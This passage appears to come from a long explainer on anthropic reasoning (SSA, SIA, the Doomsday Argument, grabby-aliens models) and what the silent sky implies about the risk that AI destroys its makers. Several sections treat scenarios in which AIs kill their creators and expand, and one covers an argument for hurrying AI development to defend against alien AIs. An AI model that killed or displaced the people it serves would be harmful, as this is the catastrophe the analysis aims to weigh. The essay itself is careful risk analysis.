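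The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a version that doesn't need a prior. If our place in history is random, there is a 95% chance that we are in neither the first 2.5% of humans nor the last 2.5%, so between about 2.8 billion and 4.3 trillion are still to come. Lacki answers with a parable about a teacher who reasons that we are probably not at the exact centre of history either. On those grounds, we can be 95% confident that the number still to be born is not within about 10% of the 109 billion born so far, which allows for many trillions or for nobody. Both conclusions follow if our place is random, so Gott's gives us no special reason to expect an end. Leslie's version avoids this problem because it compares how probable our place in history is under each hypothesis.

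SIA exactly cancels Leslie's version, as it did with the numbered rooms, so the rest of this discussion applies only to people who use SSA without SIA.

### Which observers should we count?

The Doomsday Argument predicts how many members our reference class will have, so its implications for AI depend on who belongs to that class.

We can see this in the earlier worked example, in which x_AI is 0.5, x_S is 0.1, and d is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Suppose that an expansion produces billions of times as many minds as a human-stage civilisation, that only expansions produce enough later minds to affect the result, and that expansions are too rare to interfere with one another. To isolate the effect of SSA, the table leaves out the evidence from the empty sky.

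| Reference class | Probability that d is 0.9, under SSA |
|---|---|
| Humans and their descendants only | 52% |
| Everyone in a human-stage civilisation, anywhere | 50% |
| The same, plus the descendants of civilisations that expand, but no AIs | 90% |
| All minds, including AIs | 23% |

If we count only humans, a future in which our descendants expand would make us extremely early, so SSA nearly rules it out. But that future had only a 9% chance if d is 0.1, and a 1% chance if d is 0.9, so ruling it out barely changes the odds between those two values of d. SSA therefore makes it much less likely that we will settle the Galaxy, but only slightly raises the risk from AI.

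If the reference class contains only people at our own stage, what happens to their civilisations later can't change who belongs to it, so SSA gives no evidence about d.

The third class includes people in other civilisations and all their descendants. A d of 0.1 leads to nine times as many expansions by survivors as a d of 0.9, and so to nine times as many people who are not in our position. SSA therefore favours the higher d by 9 to 1. Adding AI minds to the class reverses this result. Destructive AIs expand more often than survivors in this example, so a high d now produces more observers who are not in our position. The 23% is the same as under SIA because both rules end up dividing the weight of each hypothesis by q.

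So SSA can make AI look much more dangerous or much less, depending on whether we count the AIs among the observers. The rule doesn't specify whether we should.

### Does SSA also put the filter ahead of us?

Grace found that SSA usually raises our estimate of future filters, as SIA does, but for a different reason. Suppose each expanding civilisation produces a thousand times as many people as one at our stage. If half of civilisations expand, one person in 501 lives at our stage. If only one in a hundred expands, one person in 11 does. Finding ourselves at this stage therefore favours the lower rate of expansion by about 46 to 1.

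The reference class can also include simpler creatures. If intelligence rarely evolves from them, a random member of the class is very unlikely to live in a civilisation, so SSA favours worlds in which intelligence evolves easily. As before, this implies that the steps still ahead of us are harder.

These effects arise only if the reference class includes observers from more than one stage. If it included people at our stage and our descendants in the next century, but not the very different beings who might settle other stars, SSA would raise our estimate of the dangers of the next century but have little effect on our estimate of the obstacles to interstellar travel. SIA doesn't have this gap, because we can apply it without deciding who else is similar enough to count.

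### Why aren't we superintelligences?

Pereira chooses the widest possible reference class, all conscious minds at any place or time. But animals far outnumber humans, so we would not be typical even on Earth. Pereira therefore weights each mind by how much conscious experience it contains. Similarly, water is more typical of the Earth's surface than land because it covers more area, even though there are more countries than oceans. If human minds contain enough experience to make up for our smaller numbers, we may be fairly typical.

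The same weighting suggests that minds much greater than ours are rare. Pereira considers an AI that exceeds the cleverest human in intelligence by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse, and argues as follows.

1. If we create one such AI, many will follow.
2. If there are many, their minds will contain most of the conscious experience that ever exists.
3. We should expect to be typical, and we are not minds of that kind, so they probably don't contain most of it.
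4. So we will probably not create such an AI.

The conclusion applies to the universe as a whole. If civilisations elsewhere often built conscious superintelligences, our own minds would be just as untypical.

Suppose that superintelligences would have 99.9% of all conscious experience if civilisations commonly built them, and that you start with even odds on whether civilisations do. Finding that you are human then shifts the odds to 1,000 to 1 against. That is a large shift for an argument that uses no evidence about computers, so possible objections deserve scrutiny.

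The AIs might not be conscious. The philosopher John Searle argued that a digital computer only manipulates symbols, like somebody who answers questions in Chinese by following English instructions and understands none of the conversation. Pereira replies that a single neuron understands nothing either, and that even if Searle is right, people might build a conscious machine that works more like a brain. These are good replies, but they don't show that AIs will be conscious. Suppose you start with even odds that civilisations commonly build superintelligences, and even odds that those AIs would be conscious. The typical-observer argument then lowers the first probability only from 50% to about 33%, because it nearly rules out conscious superintelligences being common but leaves unconscious ones possible.

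There might instead be very few such AIs, but Pereira thinks that even a small number might outlast humanity and so account for most conscious experience. That depends on weighting minds by size. If every mind counted equally, one enormous AI would be a single observer among billions and would hardly make us less typical. But without the weighting, we would again have to explain why we are humans rather than more numerous animals such as mice.

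Pereira also considers whether future computers might mostly run simulations of minds like ours, which would keep us typical. Simulating a world in detail uses a lot of computing power on things that are not minds, so Pereira doubts that the people in simulations would outweigh the AIs. That conclusion seems hasty, since a simulation would only need to include the details its inhabitants noticed.

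Finally, someone could leave AIs out of the reference class. Pereira includes them because the question is why we are ourselves and not some other conscious being, which seems to cover every kind of mind. But we don't have to ask the question that broadly. The gene example works with humans alone, and a person who includes mice and AIs gets a different answer from one who includes neither. Without an independent reason to prefer one class, the 1,000 to 1 figure mostly reflects which class we chose.

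Even if Pereira's conclusion is right, we may not be safe. Pereira says that technical difficulty might prevent superintelligence, or that we might destroy ourselves first. For example, an engineered plague that killed everyone in the next ten years would prevent it. AI could also kill us without becoming the kind of mind the argument rules out, since it might not be conscious, might be much less intelligent, or might break down soon afterwards. A superintelligence that looked after its makers for a billion years would make us just as untypical as one that killed them.

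### Cook's model

These examples treat each consideration separately. Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022) combines SSA or SIA with the timing of life and the spread of civilisations. The model has eight unknowns:

- the number of hard steps,
- their typical difficulty,
- the time taken by easier steps,
- the chance of getting past any obstacles that allow only one attempt,
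- the longest time that any planet stays habitable,
- how habitable the early universe was,
- the share of civilisations that expand, and
- the speed at which they do so.

The share that expands is the same as q, since it includes expansion by destructive AIs.

Cook uses three priors, "bullish", "balanced" and "bearish", which differ in the expected number of hard steps. The balanced prior gives about even odds that, on average, less than one civilisation arises in a region the size of the observable universe. He then updates on when we exist, how long the Earth has been habitable and will remain so, and the absence of expanding civilisations.

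He tries two reference classes for SSA. One contains only observers in civilisations that have not expanded, and the other also includes observers in those that have. The table shows the resulting probability that we are alone in the observable universe.

| Prior | SIA | SSA, excluding expanded civilisations | SSA, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullish | under 0.1% | 64% | 68% |
| Balanced | under 0.1% | 85% | 89% |
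| Bearish | under 0.1% | 92% | 95% |

The choice between SIA and SSA matters far more here than the choice of prior. SIA again favours worlds with about as many expansions as an empty sky allows. SSA does not favour worlds for being more crowded, which leaves much of the probability on worlds where civilisations are extremely rare.

If we are alone, the silence is no evidence about d. So someone who starts with a 50% probability that d is high, and accepts Cook's 85% probability that we are alone, can't use the silence to lower that 50% below 42.5%. With the most favourable SSA figure in the table, 64%, the limit is 32%.

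Cook's priors assume that at least one civilisation in a hundred expands, so they don't cover the possibility of a severe late filter. If AI destroyed nearly every civilisation and almost never spread itself, q could be far below one in a hundred.

### Why doesn't Cook agree with Hanson?

Hanson and colleagues also used SSA, with a reference class of civilisations that have not yet expanded, but they explained why we appeared so early by the deadline that expanding civilisations set. Cook gets the opposite result because he finds it more plausible that there were few hard steps or that planets don't stay habitable for very long.

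Suppose, for simplicity, that equal numbers of planets stay habitable for 5 billion years and for 100 billion years. With one hard step, a long-lived planet is 20 times as likely to produce a civilisation, so about one civilisation in 21 arises on a short-lived planet like ours. With six hard steps, a long-lived planet is 20^6 times as likely to produce one, so only about one civilisation in 64 million arises on a short-lived planet. Living on a short-lived planet is therefore strong evidence against six hard steps, if long-lived planets are habitable and there is no deadline for civilisations to arise.

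Cook also objects that Hanson and colleagues changed reference classes. They estimated the number of hard steps by treating us as typical of observers on planets that last about as long as the Earth, but then called us early compared with all civilisations, including those on planets that last far longer. Among civilisations on planets like the Earth, we are not especially early, because such planets will stop producing civilisations soon after star formation ends. If we instead compare ourselves with all civilisations, our short-lived planet is evidence against the many hard steps that made us look early.

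Hanson replied in *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument* (2022) that this only restates the choice his paper offered, between accepting a deadline and assuming few hard steps or short-lived planets. If the universe fills up soon, planets that could have lasted for trillions of years lose most of their advantage. Hanson also thinks Cook's priors nearly determined the result. Their median numbers of hard steps were 0, 1 and 3. Their median for the longest habitable period was about 10 billion years, while Hanson puts the median lifetime of actual planets at 5 trillion years.

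Cook answered that a deadline only partly removes the advantage of long-lived planets. Suppose planets first became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and expanding civilisations fill the universe at 20 billion. A long-lived planet could then have 15 billion years, three times as long as the Earth. With six hard steps, that makes it 729 times as likely to produce a civilisation, so our position would remain surprising. An earlier deadline would reduce this number, but civilisations would have to expand faster or more often.

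Hanson is right that the priors matter, especially the prior on how long planets around red dwarfs stay habitable, because these stars last the longest. When Cook used a prior with a median of 500 billion years for the longest habitable period, the probability that we are alone was still about 58%. When he treated it as certain that some planets stay habitable for very long periods, the probability fell to about 30% or 10%, depending on how long he assumed those periods were. Long-lived planets would make our early date surprising enough for SSA to favour a deadline. Under SIA, we should expect others whether or not red dwarfs have habitable planets.

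The James Webb telescope's failure so far to find air on most rocky planets around red dwarfs therefore gives some support to Cook's SSA result. The reasoning is odd, because it implies that finding a thin atmosphere on a planet orbiting a nearby red dwarf would make it more likely that distant galaxies will fill with expanding civilisations, but it depends on something astronomers can measure.

### Would SSA prove that nobody else exists?

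The Doomsday Argument counts against large populations of any kind, and Lacki applies it to the people around us. Suppose you give a one-in-a-billion chance to solipsism, the idea that you are the only conscious being and imagine everyone else. If other people are real, a random human had about one chance in 100 billion of being you, whereas under solipsism the only observer was certain to be you. SSA therefore multiplies the odds of solipsism by 100 billion, so you should be about 99% sure that nobody else is conscious.

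The problem gets worse if we treat each moment of experience as a separate observer. Lacki allows 100 seconds for noticing that you exist, and estimates that counting moments this way multiplies the odds by about 3 × 10^17. By this reasoning, you should doubt that your own past and future selves are conscious.

Narrowing the reference class to humans, or even to people now alive, doesn't remove the problem. Lacki suggests spelling out the solipsist hypothesis in more detail instead. A lone observer might have imagined living as the first human, or the trillionth, or as a creature on another planet. We then have to divide the one-in-a-billion chance among all these imagined lives, and yours gets only a tiny share. This would block the argument that other people don't exist, but Lacki argues that when we spell out other hypotheses just as carefully, the Doomsday Argument fails too.

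The disagreement is clearest in an example from Leslie that Pereira uses to defend SSA. An experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 people in a later one. You have an emerald but don't know which century it is. You should bet on the later one, because if everyone bet that way, 5,000 people would win and only three would lose. Lacki accepts this sort of bet but points out that in the emerald example both groups certainly exist and you are unsure only which you belong to, whereas in the Doomsday Argument we know roughly where we are and are unsure whether the later group will ever exist.

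Lacki makes a similar point about fish. If fish are conscious, they might outnumber conscious humans by a hundred to one, so under SSA, our being human would be evidence that fish aren't conscious. But the same eight billion conscious humans would exist either way, so Lacki sees no reason for our being human to change our view of fish.

### Is SIA the only way out?

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) argues that SIA alone avoids this kind of reasoning. Suppose a device will draw a fair random number from 1 to 50 and destroy the world tomorrow if the number is 47. If it draws any other number, a thousand times as many people will live in total. Under SSA, our early place in history multiplies the odds of a 47 by 1,000, which raises its probability from one in 50 to about 95%. It seems absurd that we could predict a random draw from its consequences.

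Bostrom illustrated the same problem with Adam and Eve, who are certain to have billions of descendants if they have a child. They firmly resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. On this reasoning, Adam can be confident that a deer will come, because he would be a much more typical observer if he had no children. Bostrom's defence was that a rule of probability will mislead some people in unusual positions. The paper replies that Adam would have no good reason to expect a deer, which is a different objection from saying he might be wrong.

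That advice does not follow from SIA. SIA cancels the effect of our early place, as it does in the Doomsday Argument, so the chance of a 47 stays at one in 50.

A defender of SSA could exclude future people from the reference class. The paper calls this parochial and argues that it also ignores evidence. If Adam didn't know who he was, and thought that a world with one human was as likely as a world with ten billion, learning that he was the first would have to count as evidence for the smaller world. Excluding future people also wouldn't fix what SSA implies about the past. If archaeologists found good evidence that quadrillions of people like us had lived in prehistory, a follower of SSA would have to tell them that their data were probably wrong, because it would be very surprising to be alive now if so many people had lived earlier.

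This shows that SSA is no less presumptuous than SIA, the assumption that makes Bostrom's philosopher overconfident about physics. The paper accepts that SIA can justify surprising confidence about past events, but treats this as less troubling because we often infer unlikely past events from what we see now. It also says that nobody should be certain of SIA, so even its followers should take contrary evidence seriously. This is equally good advice for followers of SSA.

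The claim that SIA is the only way to avoid the problem is less convincing, because Lacki rejects both rules. The argument about Adam assumes that he should have a single set of probabilities for what the world is like and who he is in it, so learning who he is must change his view of the world. Lacki keeps these questions separate, arguing that facts about which observer you are can help you decide which of a theory's predictions to compare with your evidence, but don't directly make a theory with more or fewer observers more likely.

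If Lacki is right, the number of minds an AI might create is no evidence about whether anyone will build it. In the example with four reference classes, d would stay at even odds in every row.

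## Should these arguments change what we do about AI?

We may be able to act without choosing between these rules. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) asks which choice would turn out best, given that everyone in our situation will choose the same way, rather than which world we are probably in, and the answer depends on what we care about.

### One bet, two prices

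Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two identical people in identical rooms if it lands tails. Each person can pay £x for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Because the two people think alike and know the same things, either both buy the coupon or neither does.

A total utilitarian wants the sum of everyone's welfare to be as large as possible. If the coin landed heads, one person loses x, and if it landed tails, two people each gain 1 − x. The expected total is

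½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x,

so the coupon is worth buying for anything below about 67p. An average utilitarian cares about welfare per person, so the two winners count no more than one would. The expected average is

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x,

and the coupon is worth buying only below 50p.

The total utilitarian buys at 60p and the average utilitarian refuses, although both give tails a 50% chance. The total utilitarian bets like a follower of SIA, who gives tails a probability of two thirds, and the average utilitarian bets like a follower of SSA.

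This makes the presumptuous philosopher less strange. If she is a total utilitarian, she can accept very long odds on the larger universe without believing it is more likely, because if she is right, vast numbers of philosophers like her win the same bet. Armstrong treats the Doomsday Argument the same way. An average utilitarian would rather win a pound in a future with few people, because the pound raises the average more there, and so bets as if humanity's survival were unlikely.

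Average utilitarians also face a version of SSA's problem with reference classes. If the average also includes eight bystanders, the highest price worth paying rises from 50p to 64p, although the coin hasn't changed.

A causal decision theorist, who counts only what a choice causes, will object that buying my coupon doesn't make the other person buy theirs. Armstrong replies that anyone who could choose in advance for all the copies would want them to take each other's results into account. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) explores whether causal decision theorists could reach the policy that is best when judged in advance by changing how they assign probabilities to where they are in the world.

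### Should we plan for company?

In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, Finnveden applies this approach to civilisations. If civilisations like ours are ten billion times as common, ten billion times as many of them make the choice we are making. A total utilitarian should therefore act as if such civilisations are about as common as an empty sky allows, just as a follower of SIA would.

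A commenter under the post points out a case where SIA and total utilitarianism differ. Suppose that under one theory Earth is certain to have life and every other planet is barren, while under another every planet has an even chance of life. SIA favours the first theory by two to one, because we are certain to exist under it and have only an even chance under the second. A total utilitarian gives far more weight to the second, because they care about everyone who reasons as we do, on whatever kind of planet.

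The importance of a choice depends on how large its effects are as well as how many civilisations make it. SIA gives about a billion times as much weight to a world where only one civilisation in a billion expands as to one where they all do, but in the first world only one in a billion has a distant future to influence. Finnveden concludes that these two factors roughly cancel, so we should mostly focus on the scenarios that seemed most likely before we reasoned from our own existence.

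In the earlier worked example, SIA lowered the probability that d is 0.9 from 50% to 23%, because it divided the weight of each value of d by q. Suppose we are choosing the goals that will guide whatever expands from Earth, whether our descendants or an AI. The choice matters only if an expansion happens, which has probability q, so we multiply the weight of each value of d by q. This cancels the division, and we should act as if the two values of d were equally likely.

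The cancellation can fail for work that prevents extinction. Suppose civilisations have either a 10% or a 90% chance of surviving engineered plagues, and nine times as many reach our stage if the chance is 10%. The same number survive in both cases. But if every civilisation then raises its chance by one percentage point, this saves nine times as many in the more dangerous world, which should therefore count for more. (If only one civilisation in a billion survived, though, it would be unrealistic to expect anyone to add a whole percentage point.)

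*Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* shows how much the reach of our choices can matter. Of Cook's randomly simulated worlds, the one that fits SIA best has about 7,000 expanding civilisations in a region the size of the observable universe. Only 2.5% of human-stage civilisations expand in that world, and one from Earth would get about 0.1% of the space we could ever affect. The world that should count most in a total utilitarian's decisions has only about 150 expanding civilisations in a region of the same size. About 90% of civilisations expand there, and ours would get 31% of the space we could ever affect.

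Both worlds contain other expanding civilisations. In Cook's calculations, a total utilitarian should give only about 0.2% of the weight to worlds where we are alone in the observable universe. For an average utilitarian, the figure is 89% under the balanced prior, and 70% and 94% under the other two. An average utilitarian's choices matter most if we are alone, because the more minds other civilisations create, the less our descendants can change average welfare.

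These conclusions depend on how civilisations would treat each other. In Cook's simple models, a total utilitarian who thinks a war over all the available space is likely enough should act as if we are alone, because war would leave less to gain in a crowded universe. An average utilitarian who expects very profitable trade should act as if other civilisations exist.

A decision-based approach also deals better with the possibility that we live in a simulation. Finnveden accepts that most civilisations like ours may be simulated, but their simulators could switch them off at any time and might give them few resources. Real civilisations could affect far more, so a total utilitarian may still have good reason to plan as if ours is real.

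### What is our survival worth if others would take our place?

In Finnveden's simulations, Earth's probes reach on average only about 5% of the accessible space before anyone else. If we had never left, other civilisations would eventually have taken 64% of that 5%, and the rest would have stayed empty. Under other assumptions, the 64% figure ranges from roughly 50% to 80%.

Let v be the value of a unit of space that our descendants occupy, and a its value if aliens do. Preventing a plague that would have ended our civilisation then gains

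v − 0.64a

for each unit. If aliens would use the space as well as we would, this is only 36% of what it would be if nobody else existed. If they would do as much harm as we would do good, it is 164%.

The calculation is different for a destructive AI that expands, because it would keep the aliens out just as we would. If the AI's own future is worth nothing, preventing it gains the full v. So if aliens are as valuable as we are, an expanding AI is nearly three times as bad as a plague that kills everyone. An AI that killed us but did not expand would be no worse than the plague.

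### Should we build AI faster to defend ourselves from aliens?

Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that we should develop advanced AI faster because we may need it to defend ourselves against hostile aliens. He expects AI on Earth to improve itself until it far surpasses us, and sees no reason why the same shouldn't happen elsewhere. Any advanced civilisation we meet will then probably be an AI. It might destroy us because it can't be sure of our intentions or future strength, or because it wants our resources before we can use them.

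The argument needs at least four premises.

1. Hostile AIs exist near enough to reach us.
2. An AI of our own would be able and willing to protect us.
3. Getting it sooner would make a real difference.
4. The protection would outweigh any added danger from building it in a hurry.

Naudé supports the first premise with a simple game in which aliens gain by destroying us and get nothing by replying to our signals. Attacking is therefore their best move, but mainly because of the payoffs he chose. He acknowledges that superintelligent AIs might prefer to cooperate or avoid each other, and that our fears may reflect human evolution more than the likely behaviour of machines. The second premise is also uncertain because, as he writes, nobody has solved the problem of giving AI goals that match ours.

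The third premise is the weakest. He cites an estimate that we should meet an expanding civilisation in about 500 million years. If one arrives every 500 million years on average, the chance of an arrival in the next century is about one in five million. Even in the crowded world that fits SIA best in Cook's simulations, the chance of seeing an expanding civilisation in the next century, let alone meeting one, is about one in twenty million.

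If taking an extra century to develop AI reduced the risk of it destroying us by one percentage point, that benefit would be about 50,000 times as large as the added danger from aliens, even if an earlier AI would have protected us perfectly. Hurrying would also do little to help us catch up with the aliens. If they have a head start of 100 million years, gaining a century would close one millionth of the gap.

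A delay also lets distant galaxies move out of reach as the universe expands, but slowly. Finnveden estimates that a civilisation starting ten billion years from now could reach only 15% of the volume we can. At that average rate, a century's delay would reduce the volume we can reach by about two parts in a hundred million.

In a footnote, Naudé argues that an alien AI may eventually kill us if we have no advanced AI of our own, and that having one would give us at least a small chance of survival. This is a reason to build such an AI at some point, but not a reason to build it this century rather than in a thousand years.

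A hostile message could arrive sooner than a fleet of probes. Naudé mentions that aliens could broadcast a program that takes over any computer that runs it. Cook cites an admittedly shaky estimate of a 0.1% to 0.2% chance that the search for alien signals will cause human extinction in the next thousand years. That is a much larger risk than one in five million per century, but we could reduce it by being careful with the messages we receive.

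### Should AI have a lower priority than other risks?

A 2011 forum post, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, instead takes the empty sky as evidence that unfriendly AI is probably not the greatest danger we face. Most of the post gives technical reasons to doubt that an AI could quickly make itself superintelligent. A short section then argues that if life is not unique to Earth, even one other technological civilisation should have left visible traces, yet we see none, and in particular no AIs consuming the resources of space. A plague or a nuclear war would leave no such traces, so their absence isn't evidence against those dangers.

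A commenter under a copy of the post *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion* calls the Fermi-paradox argument one of the best against the danger from AIs that turn everything into paperclips. Another replies that reaching our stage may be very difficult, in which case we could be the first around here and AI could still be our biggest danger.

Like the reassuring argument, this one works only if M and x_AI are both large. The reply challenges the claim that M is large. The post argues elsewhere that most AIs would have limited goals and would not try to take over the universe, which is a reason to doubt that x_AI is large. If it isn't, the silence is little evidence that AIs don't kill their makers.

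The risk must also fall far enough to change our priorities. The post gives no figures, so suppose that the risk from AI is 10% and the risk from engineered plagues is 2%. Suppose too that the outcomes are equally bad and that a given sum of money would remove the same fraction of either risk. AI then remains the higher priority until its risk falls below 2%, a fivefold reduction. If there is a one in three chance that we are alone, the silence can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of three, which leaves it above 3%.

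The actual reduction may be far smaller. With the log-uniform prior on M, the silence reduced the risk to a typical civilisation by less than a hundredth of its size. Under SIA it reduced the risk by a factor of about 1.7, but only if we were sure that visible expansion was possible. Evidence this weak could change the order of two risks that already had almost equal priority, as AI and plagues might if plagues were less likely but cheaper to prevent. But then it would hardly matter which we put first.

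The silence is also evidence against only those AIs that expand, and they could be the worst kind. If aliens are as valuable as we are, an expanding AI that is nearly three times as bad as a plague would deserve the same priority as the plague even if it were 36% as likely.

### How much should evidence about our own AI count?

We can combine the silence with more direct evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios, provided the two are independent once we know whether AI is dangerous. Suppose we start with even odds that our AI is dangerous, and the silence favours "safe" by 2 to 1. We then run a test that 80% of dangerous AIs fail and only 10% of safe ones do. If our AI fails, that result favours "dangerous" by 8 to 1, so the combined odds of danger are 4 to 1. The probability of danger is 80%, compared with 89% if we had ignored the silence.

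If the AI fails a second, independent test of the same kind, the figures become 97% and 98%. The sky will probably look much the same for the rest of our lives, but we can keep testing, so the sky's silence should matter less and less.

Direct evidence also concerns our own AI, whereas d is only an average. An average is most useful when we know very little about our own case. If we knew exactly how our AI would behave, we wouldn't need to know what happened to anyone else's.

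Even good evidence that d is low would not show that it is safe to be careless. Very few skydivers die, partly because they check their parachutes. Likewise, if most civilisations survive AI, it may be because they took the danger seriously.
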